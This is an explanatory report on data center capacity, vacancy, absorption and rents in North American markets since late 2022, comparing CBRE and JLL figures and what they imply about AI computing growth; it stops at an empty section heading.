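# North American data center capacity and vacancy since late 2022, and what they show about AI computing growth

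## How data center capacity and vacancy are measured

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Web services, company databases, streaming video and artificial intelligence (AI) all run in data centers. Some owners use the buildings for their own computers. Others lease the capacity to tenants, which has become a branch of commercial property. Brokers in this business survey the main markets every six months and publish how much capacity exists, how much is vacant and how much is under construction.

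The property broker CBRE (2026) counted 10,903 megawatts of completed leasable capacity in mid-2026 across the eight US metropolitan areas it calls primary markets. That was a third more than a year earlier, and 1.4% of it was vacant. Researchers who start from electricity records, satellite images or chip sales reach very different totals, partly because they count different things. Most of the terms come from office and warehouse property and fit data centers less well.

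### Why megawatts

A data center's size, or capacity, is the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the average draw of a US home at 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt is enough for roughly 800 homes.

Data centers used to be measured by floor area, as offices still are. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported that megawatts were replacing square feet in lease deals, and quoted the head of the landlord Digital Realty: "Our business is all about leasing access to power." Netzer (2021), in *How to Measure the Data Center Market*, explained the change by comparing two buildings of equal floor area. One has better cooling, so its operator can fit in twice as many servers. It draws twice the power and earns about twice the revenue, but the two buildings would rate the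 same if measured in square feet. Power also tracks cost better than floor area does, since the electrical and cooling equipment behind a server costs far more than the floor under it.

AI has widened the gap between the share of a data center's floor space in use and the share of its power in use. According to CBRE, a rack (the tall frame that holds servers) once needed 3 to 10 kilowatts, while racks of AI hardware now need about 100. A few AI racks can use all the power in an older hall and leave much of its floor empty.

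Data center capacity is usually measured in megawatts of IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. The *Glossary* (2024) from DC Byte, a firm that tracks data center projects, notes that cooling limits IT power as much as wiring does. A hall with spare electricity may still be full because extra servers would overheat.

Facility power is larger. It covers IT power plus cooling, lighting and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. The ratio of the two is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

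PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW from the grid or its own generators. In its *Methodology*, the research organization Epoch AI, which estimates the size of AI data centers, uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud and internet companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Annual averages, which compare energy rather than peak power, are a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. DC Byte lists IT power, whereas the telecom research firm TeleGeography lists the total utility power allocated to a site (Hjembo, 2026, *Data Centers 101*), so the same building could correctly appear as 100 MW in one database and 140 MW in the other.

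Energy, the third quantity, is power multiplied by time and is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Drawing 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876,000 MWh, but hardly any computers run at full power all the time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave typical utilization as 50–60% of IT capacity for cloud computing and above 80% for training AI. A data center with 100 MW of IT capacity and an average PUE of 1.2 would therefore use about 578,000 MWh a year at 55% utilization and 841,000 MWh at 80%, or about 45% more.

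### Leased and owned capacity

Colocation is capacity that an owner leases to other companies. The tenant may be a bank renting a few racks or a hyperscaler renting a campus. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, both lease data centers and build their own. Leasing is often quicker and spares them the upfront capital, although building gives them full control. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips, often housed in buildings they lease.

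Leased and hyperscaler-owned data centers now have about the same total capacity. The broker JLL's year-end survey, *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026), counted 19 GW of leased inventory and 20 GW of hyperscaler-owned capacity in the United States and Canada at the end of 2025.

A vacancy rate is meaningful only for leasable capacity, because vacancy describes what a tenant could rent today. If Google builds a data center for itself and leaves a hall empty for a year, nobody else can rent that hall, Google has no reason to advertise it, and brokers have no good way of finding out that it is empty. NAIOP's *Commercial Real Estate Terms and Definitions*, the glossary of a US developers' association, therefore excludes owner-occupied buildings from the "competitive inventory" used to calculate vacancy rates.

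A broker can include buildings that hyperscalers own and occupy when calculating vacancy, in effect treating them as full. If a market has 1,000 MW of leasable capacity and 20 MW is vacant, the vacancy rate is 2%. Adding 1,000 MW of owned and occupied capacity lowers the rate to 1%, though a company looking for space has the same 20 MW to choose from. JLL began including owned buildings at the end of 2025, and Batson warned readers that vacancy rates would look lower as a result.

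### One building from plan to tenant

Suppose a developer proposes a 100 MW data center for lease. The table follows it through six half-years, with every figure in MW.

| Half-year | Event | Planned | Under construction | Of which preleased | Inventory | Vacant | Net absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The county approves the project | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Work starts | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
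| 3 | A cloud company signs for 80 MW | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Work continues | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The building opens and the cloud company moves in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| 6 | A second tenant takes the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | +20 |

Inventory, which some brokers call supply, is completed capacity, occupied or not. The pipeline is capacity under construction. Preleased capacity is the part of the pipeline that tenants have already committed to, so adding it to the pipeline would count it twice. JLL's term "precommitted" is broader because it also includes buildings that hyperscalers are putting up for themselves. DC Byte uses "committed" for capacity that it is confident someone will build, whether or not it has a tenant.

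NAIOP calls a project proposed until it has its municipal approvals and planned after that, but announcements and press releases seldom keep to the distinction. For North and South America together in the first half of 2026, Cushman & Wakefield's *Americas Data Center Update* (2026) listed 50.3 GW in operation, 37.7 GW under construction and 285 GW planned, so a gigawatt total that doesn't name the stage could be off by a factor of five or more.

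Occupancy does not measure how much of the leased capacity tenants use. NAIOP's glossary defines occupied space as inventory minus vacant space, and uses a separate term, shadow space, for space that a tenant leases but does not use. For data centers, the relevant difference is between reserved power and used power. CBRE reported that more US leases now require tenants to pay for 60% to 85% of their reserved power even if they draw less. A fully leased hall adds nothing to vacancy, even if its servers are idle or have not yet arrived.

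### Vacancy and absorption

The vacancy rate is a simple fraction:

vacancy rate = vacant capacity ÷ inventory

Unfinished buildings appear in neither number. Net absorption, the usual gauge of demand, is the change in occupied capacity over a period:

net absorption = occupied capacity at the end − occupied capacity at the start

Occupied capacity is inventory minus vacant capacity, and inventory grows when builders finish something. Substituting one into the other gives an identity, true by arithmetic whatever the market is doing:

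net absorption = completions − change in vacant capacity

(If owners close or demolish buildings during the period, that capacity comes off completions.)

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 MW, 100 MW is vacant, so the vacancy rate is 10%. Over a year, builders finish 200 MW, and at the end 60 MW is vacant. Vacant capacity has fallen by 40 MW, so net absorption is 200 + 40 = 240 MW. This equals the rise in occupied capacity, from 900 to 1,140 MW. Inventory is now 1,200 MW and the vacancy rate is 5%. Tenants could take more capacity than builders finished because some existing capacity was vacant.

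If the same market starts the year with 10 MW vacant, or 1%, and builders again finish 200 MW, tenants can absorb at most 210 MW. Absorption is 210 MW whether tenants want 250 MW or 1,000 MW. In any later year that starts with no vacant capacity, absorption cannot exceed what builders finish that year.

In a full market, absorption measures the pace of construction rather than demand. The excess demand appears instead in higher rents, leases on unbuilt capacity, or tenants going to another region. Similarly, a vacancy rate stuck at 1% shows that tenants are taking nearly everything on offer, but not how much more they would have taken.

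North American markets have moved from having ample vacant capacity to having very little. CBRE's *North American Data Center Report H1 2019* (2019) covered seven primary markets, where capacity grew by 200 MW in six months and tenants absorbed 171 MW, adding about 29 MW to vacancy. Vacant capacity across the seven markets adds up to about 266 MW, or 11% of inventory, enough for tenants to keep expanding for months without new construction. The totals in CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* imply that about 130 MW was vacant in eight markets at the end of that year. Tenants had absorbed 2,498 MW there during the year, so the vacant capacity would have lasted less than three weeks at that rate. Inventory had grown by roughly 2,500 MW, almost exactly the amount absorbed, as it must when vacant capacity barely changes.

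The identity also helps identify figures that define absorption differently. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gave 2.2 GW of colocation absorption in the first half of that year against 1.6 GW of completions, in a market that was already close to full. JLL counts preleasing as absorption, so in the table above it would record the cloud company's 80 MW in half-year 3, not half-year 5. The gap was far wider a year later, when Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reported 25 GW absorbed in six months on JLL's count, with most tenants signing for 2028. Tenants did not move into 25 GW of data centers in those six months, as JLL had counted only 9 GW of completions in all of 2025. Such a total is a good measure of what tenants have promised to take, but it should not be added to or subtracted from inventory or vacancy.

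### AI compute, doubling times and the 2022 baseline

A megawatt of data center capacity can power any kind of computer, not only AI chips. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic in AI models, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or in-house designs such as Google's. AI compute is the total calculating capacity of these chips, and frontier AI compute is the part used by developers of the most capable models. (JLL's unrelated term "frontier markets" refers to regions such as West Texas that had little data center capacity a decade ago.) Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip rated at twice that speed counts as two. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because most leading developers use it for training, the long computation that produces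 a model. Running the finished model for users, called inference, more often relies on other number formats, so the conversion is less accurate for inference. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that 20,840 H100s need about 25.9 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network. Later chips that do more calculations per watt can raise AI compute without adding megawatts, so compute and capacity can grow at different rates.

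Comparing those rates is easier with doubling times. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 20% a year doubles a quantity in 3.8 years, 100% in one year, and 200% (a tripling) in about seven and a half months. The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for savings accounts and fails here, since it would give 0.7 years for growth of 100%. With two readings and no annual rate, the doubling time is the interval multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the ratio. Metzger and Wobschall (2026), in *From niche to necessity*, cited CBRE counts for the eight primary markets of about 2,940 MW five years earlier and just over 9,400 MW at the end of 2025. The ratio is 3.2, and the doubling time almost exactly three years.

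Comparisons over time usually start in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a mass-market product. The date is convenient because brokers' year-end counts for 2022 fall only a month later, but growth since then was not necessarily caused by AI. DC Byte estimates that a data center that has yet to break ground may take one to two years to build, so much of what opened in 2023 must have been under way before ChatGPT's release. The market was also already tightening. Annual net absorption in CBRE's primary markets rose from 330 MW in 2020 to 751 MW in 2022, in the series that Metzger and Wobschall reproduced. In JLL's revised series for North America, which includes hyperscaler-owned capacity, vacancy fell from 5% at the end of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2022, and only to 1% over the next three years. Cloud computing drove much of the earlier growth and has kept growing, so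 attributing the later increase to AI requires evidence about what tenants run in the buildings.

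## Capacity and vacancy in the eight largest US markets

CBRE publishes the longest consistent series on leasable data centers, and was already surveying its primary US markets every six months when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The series covers wholesale colocation, in which a tenant leases a large block of capacity, typically 250 kilowatts or more, rather than a few racks. The eight primary markets are Northern Virginia, Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth, Phoenix, Chicago, Silicon Valley, the New York Tri-State area and Hillsboro, a suburb of Portland, Oregon.

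The eight largest markets had 4,097 MW of inventory at the end of 2022, calculated by subtracting capacity added in the first half of 2023 from the mid-2023 total. The market totals in CBRE's *North American Data Center Construction Rises 25% to Record High* (2023) add up to 4,588.6 MW at mid-2023, and CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2023* (2023) reports that 491.5 MW of that was new since December. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2022* (2023) put year-end inventory at 3,928.7 MW, but that count left out Hillsboro, which CBRE still treated as a secondary market.

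| Date | Inventory (MW) | Vacancy rate | Vacant (MW) | Net absorption in the half-year (MW) | Pipeline (MW) | Preleased share of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 4,097 | 3.2% | 131 | 266 | 2,109 | – |
| Mid-2023 | 4,589 | 3.3% | 151 | 469 | 2,288 | 73% |
| End of 2023 | 5,174 | 3.7% | 191 | 538 | 3,078 | 83% |
| Mid-2024 | 5,689 | 2.8% | 159 | 546 | 3,872 | 79% |
| End of 2024 | 6,923 | 1.9% | 132 | 1,263 | 6,350 | – |
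| Mid-2025 | 8,155 | 1.6% | 130 | 1,304 | 5,243 | 74% |
| End of 2025 | 9,432 | 1.4% | 132 | 1,194 | 5,994 | – |
| Mid-2026 | 10,903 | 1.4% | 148 | 1,456 | 7,481 | 80% |

Several of these numbers are calculated. Vacant megawatts are the vacancy rate times inventory, except in mid-2026, when CBRE listed them by market. The 3.2% vacancy rate for 2022 covers seven markets. Absorption in each second half is the year's total minus the first half's, and the mid-2025 figure is calculated from the 11.7% rise that CBRE reported a year later. A dash marks a date with no stated share.

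Inventory grew 2.7-fold in three and a half years, doubling about every two and a half years. Annual growth rose from 17% in 2022 to 26% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Builders added roughly 500 to 600 MW every six months until the second half of 2024, when they added 1,234 MW. They have kept up at least that pace since.

### The vacant stock in megawatts

The vacancy rate has more than halved since the end of 2022 because inventory grew. Vacant capacity rose slightly over the same period, from 131 MW to 148 MW. Had it stayed at 131 MW, the mid-2026 rate would have been 1.2%. Since the peak at the end of 2023, the rate has fallen by more than 60%, while vacant capacity has fallen by less than a quarter, from 191 MW to 148 MW.

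Most of the earlier surplus was gone before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can't have had much to do with the decline. MBA NewsLink's *Record Low Data Center Vacancies Despite Increased Supply in H1 2022* (2022) reported CBRE's finding that vacancy in seven markets dropped from 10.3% in mid-2021 to 3.8% in mid-2022. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2022* (2022) reported inventory of 3,711 MW after a year of 20% growth, which means vacant capacity fell from about 320 MW to about 140 MW. CBRE attributed the drop to demand from large cloud providers, social media companies and corporate users.

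Vacant capacity then grew for a year after ChatGPT's release, partly because of Silicon Valley. The vacancy rate there rose from 2.3% to 6.3% in the first half of 2023, according to CBRE's *Silicon Valley* (2023). That accounts for about 16 MW of the 20 MW rise across all eight markets. The vacancies were mostly in older buildings, while new ones were full, and CBRE had not yet seen any AI demand in that market.

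That detail may help explain why the total has stayed between 130 and 191 MW through such a large expansion. Some capacity is always between tenants, and some is in halls that few tenants want. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2024* (2024) noted that many existing data centers lacked the infrastructure for high-power computing. A market can therefore be effectively full well before its vacancy rate reaches zero.

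Even so, conditions got tighter for tenants because they now lease much more. The vacant stock at the end of 2022 would have lasted about nine weeks at that year's rate of absorption. The mid-2026 stock would last about three weeks at the rate of the preceding twelve months.

### Absorption tested against completions

CBRE's figures for the first half of 2026 closely fit the absorption identity. Inventory rose by 1,471 MW and absorption was 1,456 MW, so vacant capacity should have grown by 15 MW. It grew by about 16 MW, from 132 to 148, and rounding in the 1.4% vacancy rate could easily explain the difference.

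The identity is less accurate for each half of 2025 taken separately. Absorption exceeded inventory growth by 71 MW in the first six months, which should have halved the vacant stock, but the stock barely changed. In the second six months, the discrepancy was similar in size but in the opposite direction. The full-year figures balance to within about 11 MW, so CBRE probably recorded some new buildings and the tenants moving into them in different halves. Absorption for a single half-year could therefore be off by about 5%.

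Since 2022, absorption has closely followed completions. Over the three and a half years, inventory grew by 6,806 MW and tenants absorbed 6,770 MW, or 99.5% of that growth. In 2022, by contrast, tenants in seven markets absorbed 687 MW while inventory grew by only about 570 MW, so about 116 MW came from vacant stock.

CBRE reported that absorption rose 38% in 2025. Builders added about 44% more capacity that year than in 2024, which in a full market is enough to explain the rise. CBRE's head of data centers, Pat Lynch, said the "surge in leasing" reflected how fast people and businesses were adopting AI tools. The figures don't establish that, but they do show there was no glut, since unwanted buildings would have stood vacant.

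### Leases on unfinished buildings

Preleasing is a better indicator of tenant demand. AZ Big Media's *Phoenix ranks No. 3 in U.S. for data center leasing activity*, citing CBRE's survey, reported that tenants had preleased 44% of the 727.6 MW under construction in seven markets at the end of 2021. The share was 73% by mid-2023 and has since moved between 73% and 83% with no clear trend. Preleased capacity grew from about 320 MW at the end of 2021 to 1,673 MW in mid-2023 and roughly 6,015 MW in mid-2026.

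Occupied capacity plus preleased capacity is the total that tenants have committed to, and the change in that total over a year approximates net new leasing. CBRE doesn't publish the total, but we can calculate it from CBRE's figures.

| Year to | Rise in occupied capacity (MW) | Rise in preleased capacity (MW) | Net new commitments (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 1,093 | 1,383 | 2,476 |
| Mid-2025 | 2,495 | 839 | 3,334 |
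| Mid-2026 | 2,730 | 2,120 | 4,850 |

Demand was still accelerating in the latest year, although absorption had nearly levelled off. Net new commitments were 45% larger than the year before, while the rise in occupied capacity was only 9% larger. Tenants committed to about 4.9 GW, and builders finished 2.7 GW. A lease signed before construction starts is counted only when work begins, so the timing is approximate, and some of the 2026 jump in commitments may come from older leases on projects that have now broken ground.

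In mid-2026, slightly under 1,500 MW of the pipeline had no tenant. CBRE described this as about six months of demand "at the current absorption rate", one of its most quoted figures. The speed of construction determines that rate. At the pace of net new commitments in the table, tenants would take the remaining capacity in less than four months.

The size of the pipeline is harder to interpret because it grows when construction takes longer as well as when demand rises. It tripled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, dipped in 2025 as permits and power connections delayed projects, and reached a record in 2026. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2024* (2025) attributed the 2024 surge partly to strong demand and partly to longer construction times. At the past year's completion rate, the mid-2026 pipeline would take about 2.7 years to finish.

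### Rents by lease size

CBRE reports monthly asking rents per kilowatt of leased capacity, usually excluding electricity. The average for the smallest leases it tracks, 250 to 500 kilowatts, rose from $137.90 at the end of 2022 to about $196 at the end of 2025. It rose another 4.3% in early 2026 to roughly $204, up 48% in three and a half years. At that price, one megawatt costs about $2.5 million a year before electricity.

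Rents for these leases rose fastest in 2023, by 18.6%, the same year the vacancy rate rose. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2023* (2024) attributed the rent increase to limited supply and strong demand. Rent growth slowed to 12.6% in 2024 and 6.5% in 2025, even as vacancy fell.

Upward pressure on rents had shifted to larger leases. By the end of 2024, landlords had sharply reduced or withdrawn the volume discounts that large tenants used to get. In Hillsboro, the average rent for a lease of 3 to 10 MW rose from $115 to $167.50 in one year. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025) then reported that rents for leases above 10 MW had risen over six months by 13.8% in Northern Virginia, 15.4% in Chicago and 19% in Silicon Valley.

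By the first half of 2026, medium-sized leases were rising fastest:

| Lease size | Change in average asking rent, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 250–500 kW | +4.3% |
| 500 kW–3 MW | +7.9% |
| 3–10 MW | +8.3% |
| Over 10 MW | +6.7% |

Rents for leases above 10 MW didn't change in Hillsboro or Silicon Valley and rose just 1.5% in Northern Virginia, which CBRE attributed to a lack of transactions. This slower growth is not a sign of weaker demand. When a market has no space left to lease, asking rents, like absorption, stop reflecting additional demand.

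The volume discount may also persist in some places. GlobeSt's *US Data Center Capacity Reaches Record Levels But More Still Needed* (2025) gave CBRE's mid-2025 range for Northern Virginia as $190 to $235 for leases starting at 250 kilowatts. A year later, the range for leases above 10 MW was about $160 to $185, according to Data Center Frontier's *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*.

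### Northern Virginia, Atlanta and the other six

Local markets have very different histories, which the national total doesn't show. The mid-2026 figures below come from CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026).

| Market | Inventory, mid-2023 (MW) | Inventory, mid-2026 (MW) | Growth | Vacant, mid-2026 (MW) | Vacancy rate, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
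| Northern Virginia | 2,254 | 4,497 | 2.0× | 10.8 | 0.2% |
| Atlanta | 271 | 1,803 | 6.7× | 29.5 | 1.6% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 499 | 1,433 | 2.9× | 39.6 | 2.8% |
| Phoenix | 360 | 1,069 | 3.0× | 12.1 | 1.1% |
| Chicago | 368 | 911 | 2.5× | 20.0 | 2.2% |
| Silicon Valley | 411 | 509 | 1.2× | 21.2 | 4.2% |
| Hillsboro | 248 | 491 | 2.0× | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| New York Tri-State | 178 | 190 | 1.1× | 13.7 | 7.2% |

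Northern Virginia has 41% of the inventory, so its low vacancy pulls down the overall rate. It was nearly full long before the other seven markets. CBRE's *Primary Market* (2023) put its vacancy at 0.98% at the end of 2022, already a record low, and Data Center Frontier gives 0.24% for mid-2026. Tenants have taken all the capacity due to open there this year. In the other seven markets combined, vacancy fell from about 5.6% in mid-2023 to 2.1% in mid-2026, so they account for most of the recent fall in the overall rate.

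A market with vacant capacity may still have no room for a large tenant, because a company that needs 20 MW in one place can't assemble it from ten scattered halls. According to Data Center Frontier's summary of CBRE's local reports, Hillsboro has no building with 5 MW free in one block, and Chicago will have none in 2026. New York has the highest vacancy rate of the eight markets, but tenants who need more than 5 MW have few options there. Its rents for leases above 10 MW rose 19% in six months, the largest increase anywhere. The effective vacancy rate is probably below 1.4% for the tenants who account for most of the growth.

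Atlanta changed most. Its inventory grew from 310 MW in mid-2024 to 1,000 MW at the end of that year. It absorbed 692 MW in those six months, more than half of the total for all eight markets. According to CBRE's *North American Data Center Construction Hit New Heights in 2024* (2025), this was the first year in which any primary market absorbed more than Northern Virginia. In mid-2026 Atlanta also passed Northern Virginia in capacity under construction, with 2,882 MW against 2,420 MW.

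Power supply explains much of this. CBRE reported in early 2023 that Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main utility, would supply much less power for new projects until 2026, and that Atlanta was benefiting. Tax incentives, available construction workers and low operating costs also helped Atlanta. Tenants there now sign leases for ready-to-use halls about a year before completion and for custom-built ones about two and a half years before.

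Atlanta's growth is easier to date than that of most markets. In much of the country, data centers that opened in 2024 could have been planned before ChatGPT's release, since CBRE found in 2023 that hyperscalers were securing space 24 to 36 months ahead of delivery. But Atlanta had only 150 MW under construction at the end of 2022, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Pricing Nears Record Highs* (2024), so at least 540 of the 690 MW that opened there in late 2024 must have started construction after ChatGPT's release, though some of the planning could be older. CBRE attributed a 26% rise in Atlanta rents in the year to mid-2024 largely to AI companies, although cloud providers were still leasing most of the capacity across the eight markets at that point.

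### Secondary markets and missing places

CBRE also follows eight secondary markets: Southern California, Austin–San Antonio, Central Washington, Seattle, Houston, Denver, Minneapolis and Charlotte–Raleigh. Together they had about 1.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, less than a third of Northern Virginia's total. Vacancy there was much higher, at 12.7% in mid-2023 and 9.7% in mid-2024, when the rate in the primary markets was 2.8%.

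Averages for such small markets are unstable. CBRE's *Houston* (2025) reported 19.7% vacancy after one operator opened one batch of new capacity. Austin and San Antonio had only 1.7% two years earlier, according to CBRE's *Austin/San Antonio* (2023). A shortage in the big hubs can coexist with spare capacity elsewhere because many tenants want to be near their existing data centers, network connections or customers.

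CBRE also keeps its list of "primary" markets fixed, even when other markets outgrow them. It found that Southern California, Austin–San Antonio and Central Washington had each overtaken the New York area by the end of 2025, but New York is still on the list. More importantly for AI, the list leaves out the places where developers are building some of the largest new campuses. CBRE expects West Texas to become one of the five largest colocation markets in North America by 2028, but the 10,903 MW includes none of its capacity.

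CBRE's eight-market total also excludes Canada and Mexico, despite the "North American" in its report titles. CBRE listed Toronto separately, although it had 312 MW in mid-2024, more than Atlanta or New York. The total also excludes buildings that hyperscalers own and occupy, wherever they are, which is one reason JLL's total for the continent is so much larger. CBRE's global survey covers only four North American markets, so the survey's growth and vacancy rates don't belong in the same series as the eight-market figures.

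### Restatements and CBRE's own interest

CBRE revises old figures, usually without much explanation. In early 2024 it put the pipeline at the end of 2023 at 3,077.8 MW. Eighteen months later it gave 3,245.2 MW for the same date, about 5% more. In its mid-2025 tables, it noted that it had revised inventory and absorption to match "verified market activity and recent deliveries". Figures also vary slightly within a single survey. CBRE's material for the end of 2025 gives the average rent for the smallest leases as $194.95, $195.94 and $196.25 in different places.

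These differences are too small to undermine a finding as large as a 2.7-fold increase in inventory, but they matter more for small changes. On an inventory of 10 GW, the difference between a vacancy rate of 1.4% and one of 1.6% is about 20 MW, less than a single restatement can change the totals. CBRE has repeatedly announced "record low" vacancy since 2025 on the basis of differences this small.

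CBRE also profits from the market it measures, because it arranges leases, sales and loans for data centers and manages the buildings. Data center services brought in more than $700 million of CBRE's $11.2 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Davis, 2026, *CBRE Reports Strong Q2 Amid Data Center Revenues, Office Leasing Gains*). The investment bank William Blair estimated in *CRE Services a Quiet Champion of the Data Center Boom* that data centers supplied about 10% of CBRE's adjusted operating earnings in 2024, up from 3% in 2021. Talk of scarcity encourages tenants to sign early and investors to pay for new buildings, and brokers earn fees from both.

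The incentive is a better reason to distrust CBRE's commentary than its counts. Landlords and tenants know their own buildings and would notice large errors, and the inventory, vacancy and absorption figures fit together closely in most periods. CBRE's forecasts have also tended to be too low, while a sales pitch would tend to make them too high. In March 2024 it expected construction to exceed 3,500 MW that year, and the total reached 6,350 MW. In early 2026 it predicted that the construction pipeline would not set a new record that year, but by June the pipeline was 18% above the old one. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* had by then raised the expected preleased share for 2026 from 70% to 80%.

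## Why brokers' totals differ

At the end of 2025, CBRE counted 9.4 GW of data center capacity and JLL counted 39 GW. Their demand figures differed even more. For the first half of 2026, CBRE reported 1.46 GW of net absorption and JLL reported 25 GW. The two brokers survey different places, include different owners, and count different events as "absorption."

| | JLL, mid-2025 | CBRE, mid-2025 | JLL, end of 2025 | CBRE, end of 2025 | JLL, mid-2026 | CBRE, mid-2026 |
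|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (GW) | 15.5 | 8.2 | 39 | 9.4 | – | 10.9 |
| Vacancy rate | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1% | 1.4% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Absorbed since January (GW) | 2.2 | 1.3 | – | 2.5 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Completed since January (GW) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9 | 2.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Pipeline (GW) | 7.8 | 5.2 | 35 | 6.0 | 66 | 7.5 |
| Committed share of pipeline | 73% | 74% | 92% | – | 95% | 80% |

JLL's mid-2025 figures cover only leased capacity. Its later figures add hyperscaler-owned buildings and more than 40 markets. CBRE's figures cover wholesale colocation in its eight primary markets throughout the period.

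### Owners and places

Most of the gap between JLL's and CBRE's inventory totals comes from hyperscalers' own buildings, which CBRE doesn't count. These buildings made up 20 GW of JLL's 39 GW at the end of 2025.

The other 19 GW is leased, and it is still twice CBRE's total. That ratio has hardly changed since mid-2024, when JLL put leased capacity in the United States at 12 GW and CBRE had 5.7 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Highlights from the Latest CBRE, JLL 'State of the Market' Reports*. Their vacancy rates were nearly identical, at 3% and 2.8%. A year later, JLL's inventory was 15.5 GW and CBRE's was 8.2 GW.

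Part of the difference in leased capacity arises because JLL includes markets that are not on CBRE's primary list. JLL's mid-2025 survey covered 17 markets in the United States and Canada. About 3 GW of the 15.5 GW of leased capacity it counted was in places outside CBRE's list, such as Austin–San Antonio, Columbus and Toronto. The remaining 12.5 GW was in roughly the same eight areas where CBRE found 8.2 GW.

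Market boundaries and lease sizes probably explain much of the remaining difference. JLL counted 1,045 MW in the Pacific Northwest, whereas CBRE's primary market there covers only Hillsboro, which had 491 MW a year later. JLL counted 723 MW in New York and New Jersey, while CBRE counted 190 MW in the New York Tri-State area, also a year later. JLL also tracks leases below 250 kilowatts, which CBRE's wholesale survey excludes, and these small leases may matter more in New York than in markets with many large campuses.

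JLL's count for Northern Virginia includes shells, which are buildings that a landlord hands over for the tenant to fit out. Shells made up 240 MW of the 647 MW that JLL recorded as absorbed there in the first half of 2025. If CBRE leaves some of them out, that would help explain why JLL's inventory of 5,574 MW was already about 1.1 GW larger than the one CBRE published a year later.

JLL's wider survey also changed the ranking of markets. Columbus went from 506 MW in the mid-2025 edition to 3,541 MW in the next one, of which hyperscalers owned 2,622 MW. Builders finished only a little over 400 MW of leasable capacity there in the six months between editions, so most of the increase came from the wider survey. The Pacific Northwest went from 1,045 MW to 4,120 MW, while Northern Virginia rose only to 6,315 MW. Omaha (1,378 MW) and Des Moines (1,101 MW) had not appeared in the earlier edition.

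The brokers' growth rates differ much less than their totals. JLL counted 9 GW of completions in 2025, which implies that its inventory grew by 30% from about 30 GW at the start of the year. CBRE's inventory grew by 36%. The gap is sometimes wider. In the year to mid-2025, leased capacity in the United States grew by about 26% in JLL's data and 43% in CBRE's, partly because CBRE's total is smaller and Atlanta's sudden expansion therefore raised it by a larger percentage.

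### The break in JLL's vacancy series

JLL put leased vacancy at 2.6% at the end of 2024 (Steele, 2025, *Record-low data center vacancy fuels modern-day "gold rush"*) and at 2.3% in mid-2025. In February 2026, it announced that vacancy had held at 1% "for the second consecutive year", which would make the figure for the end of 2024 1% rather than 2.6%.

JLL had recalculated its history with the wider inventory, which Batson had warned would lower the rate. A short calculation shows by how much.

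At mid-2025, 2.3% of 15.5 GW was about 0.36 GW of vacant capacity. JLL's wider inventory grew from about 30 GW to 39 GW during the year, so it was probably close to 35 GW at the midpoint:

0.36 GW ÷ 35 GW ≈ 1.0%

The same calculation works for the end of 2024. Leased inventory was then about 13.9 GW (15.5 GW minus the 1.6 GW completed in the next six months), and 2.6% of that is also 0.36 GW. Dividing 0.36 GW by 30 GW gives 1.2%, which rounds to 1%.

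The larger denominator is therefore enough to explain the whole drop. That it does so is an inference, because JLL also added markets that may have had vacant capacity. Those markets can't have had much, or the new rate would have been higher.

Columbus, for example, had 6 MW vacant at the end of 2025, which is 0.7% of its 919 MW of leased capacity and 0.2% of its 3,541 MW total.

The vacancy rate for leased capacity was probably about 2% at the end of 2025, but JLL's rounding makes it hard to be precise. A published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% of the 39 GW, or roughly 0.2 to 0.6 GW. That is between 1% and 3% of the 19 GW that is leased. JLL's new series therefore can't show whether the leasing market tightened or loosened after mid-2025. CBRE's series can show this for eight markets, and its vacancy rate barely moved.

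JLL cites 99% occupancy as evidence against a bubble, but about half of the occupied capacity is in buildings that hyperscalers own and use themselves.

A continental average also does not show where the vacant capacity is. At mid-2025, Southern California had 48 MW vacant and Northern Virginia had 30 MW, although Northern Virginia's inventory was almost 16 times larger. JLL noted that older space in Southern California was hard to lease, while tenants were preleasing new buildings.

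### What JLL's 25 GW of absorption counts

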